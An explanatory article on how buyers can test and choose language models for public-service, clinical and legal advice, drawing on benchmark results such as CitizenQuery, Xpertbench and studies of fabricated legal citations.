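People who ask a chatbot about benefits, tax or immigration often can't check the answer and may act on it directly. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, turned pages from the British government's website, gov.uk, into 22,066 questions with expected answers. They scored 11 models with F1@K, setting K to the number of facts in the expected answer. These are five of the results:

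| Model | Average F1@K | Median F1@K | Claims beyond the number in the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.873 | 0.923 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.847 | 0.923 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.815 | 0.897 | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.810 | 0.956 | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.745 | 0.857 | 5.7 |

ChatGPT 5.2 has the best median of the five but the fourth-best average. Its typical answer was very good, but more of its answers scored very badly. Expected loss depends on the average, and in public services the worst answers may cause most of the harm, so Claude Haiku 4.5 would be the safer choice on these figures. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's scores cover only 500 of the questions, while those of most of the other models cover 7,355. F1@K also doesn't distinguish false answers from incomplete ones.

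The scores look too high. Claude Haiku 4.5's median implies that the expected answer supported at least 86% of the claims in a typical response, but expected answers average only about 500 characters and contain far fewer claims than Haiku made. The judge, a small Llama model, probably marked many claims as supported when they weren't.

Each of the 11 models declined fewer than 1.5% of the questions. Majithia and colleagues also showed the models three example answers, and six of the models then made fewer claims. Five of those six scored lower, mostly by a point or two. A government department that wants short answers should therefore check that its instructions don't lead the model to leave out information people need.

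### A selection procedure

The first step is to list the points an answer must include for each common type of question. The people who do the work should write this list, because they know which omissions would make an answer unsafe or unusable. In ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,346 professional tasks, experts label each point as essential, important or optional and give it a weight from 1 to 10. Two levels of importance would probably be enough for most buyers.

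Even carefully compiled reference lists can have gaps, so an answer that seems to contain a false claim is worth rechecking before it counts against the model. The Department of Labor's attorneys take more than six months to compile their survey, but Afane and colleagues found that it had missed self-employment assistance programmes or laws in five states. After they corrected gaps like these, STARA's measured accuracy rose from 83% to 92%.

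The next step is to set a minimum standard for each measure before seeing any results. A clinic might require no critical omissions in the test, no more than one false claim in ten answers, and no more than five minutes' checking per answer. With these standards, good performance elsewhere can't make up for missed drug interactions. The clinic can then use the expected-loss rule to choose among the models that pass.

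A small test can't show that critical omissions are rare, even if none turn up. To be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than 5% of answers, a buyer needs 59 answers without one. For fewer than 1%, the buyer needs 299. Most small firms won't grade that many by hand, but they can check a large set of answers for must-have points and check every claim in a smaller set.

The test questions should come from the buyer's own work, because models' strengths vary by field. In *Xpertbench*, GPT-5.4 scored 85% on finance but 43% on science and engineering, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best in law and the humanities. The test should also use the same product, instructions and answer length as the real work. When Wu and colleagues asked for complete advice in about 200 or 500 words, the general models improved but the clinical tools got worse. Every model also did worse when they changed case details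 that should not have affected the advice, so it helps to include a few questions in more than one version.

Buyers should repeat the test after every model update. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up all the cases they cited. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024 but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so checking each document takes longer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study of legal AI as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks, so a published result for an older version can't replace a new test.

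The test questions should stay private. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on the public part of their benchmark, it scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

### Pairing a drafter with a checker

Buyers can get completeness and accuracy from different models by using one with high coverage to write the draft and another to look for errors. The evidence that this works is mixed.

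Wu and colleagues tested having one model revise another's medical advice, having a model revise its own, and having one model combine several independent answers. Only some teams of models did better than the best single model, and the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. Scores were 2.6 points higher on average when a model revised another model's answer than when it revised its own, probably because models from different companies make somewhat different mistakes.

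Checking legal citations is harder. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs, added some case summaries written by language models, and had five models look for the bad citations. GPT-5, with search tools, found 84.4% of them, but its F1 was only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten of the citations it flagged were correct. It found only 53% of the citations with wrong page numbers and took an average of 15 steps per excerpt. Newer models would probably do better.

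Automatically deleting every claim that a checker like this flags could make an answer worse. In that test, GPT-5 seems to have flagged about 40% of the good citations. Suppose a checker with the same error rates reviewed answer B from the GDPR example, which has 12 true claims and 4 false ones. On average, it would remove 3.4 of the false claims and 4.8 of the true ones. Precision would rise from 0.75 to about 0.92, but coverage would fall from 1.00 to 0.60. Having a person review the flagged claims would be better, because they could keep the true ones.

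A checker that only tests claims also can't restore missing points. To catch those, the second model needs the must-have list and an instruction to report anything absent. Even that may not be enough. The drinking-water system that Nakarmi and colleagues tested searched again whenever it found a gap, but raters did not find its answers more complete.

People also make mistakes when they check a model's answers. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 101 physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their scores, but they still did worse than the leading models did alone, partly because they left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. If they had added all its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's. A form that made doctors accept or reject each recommendation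 might capture some of that gain, though the trial did not test one.
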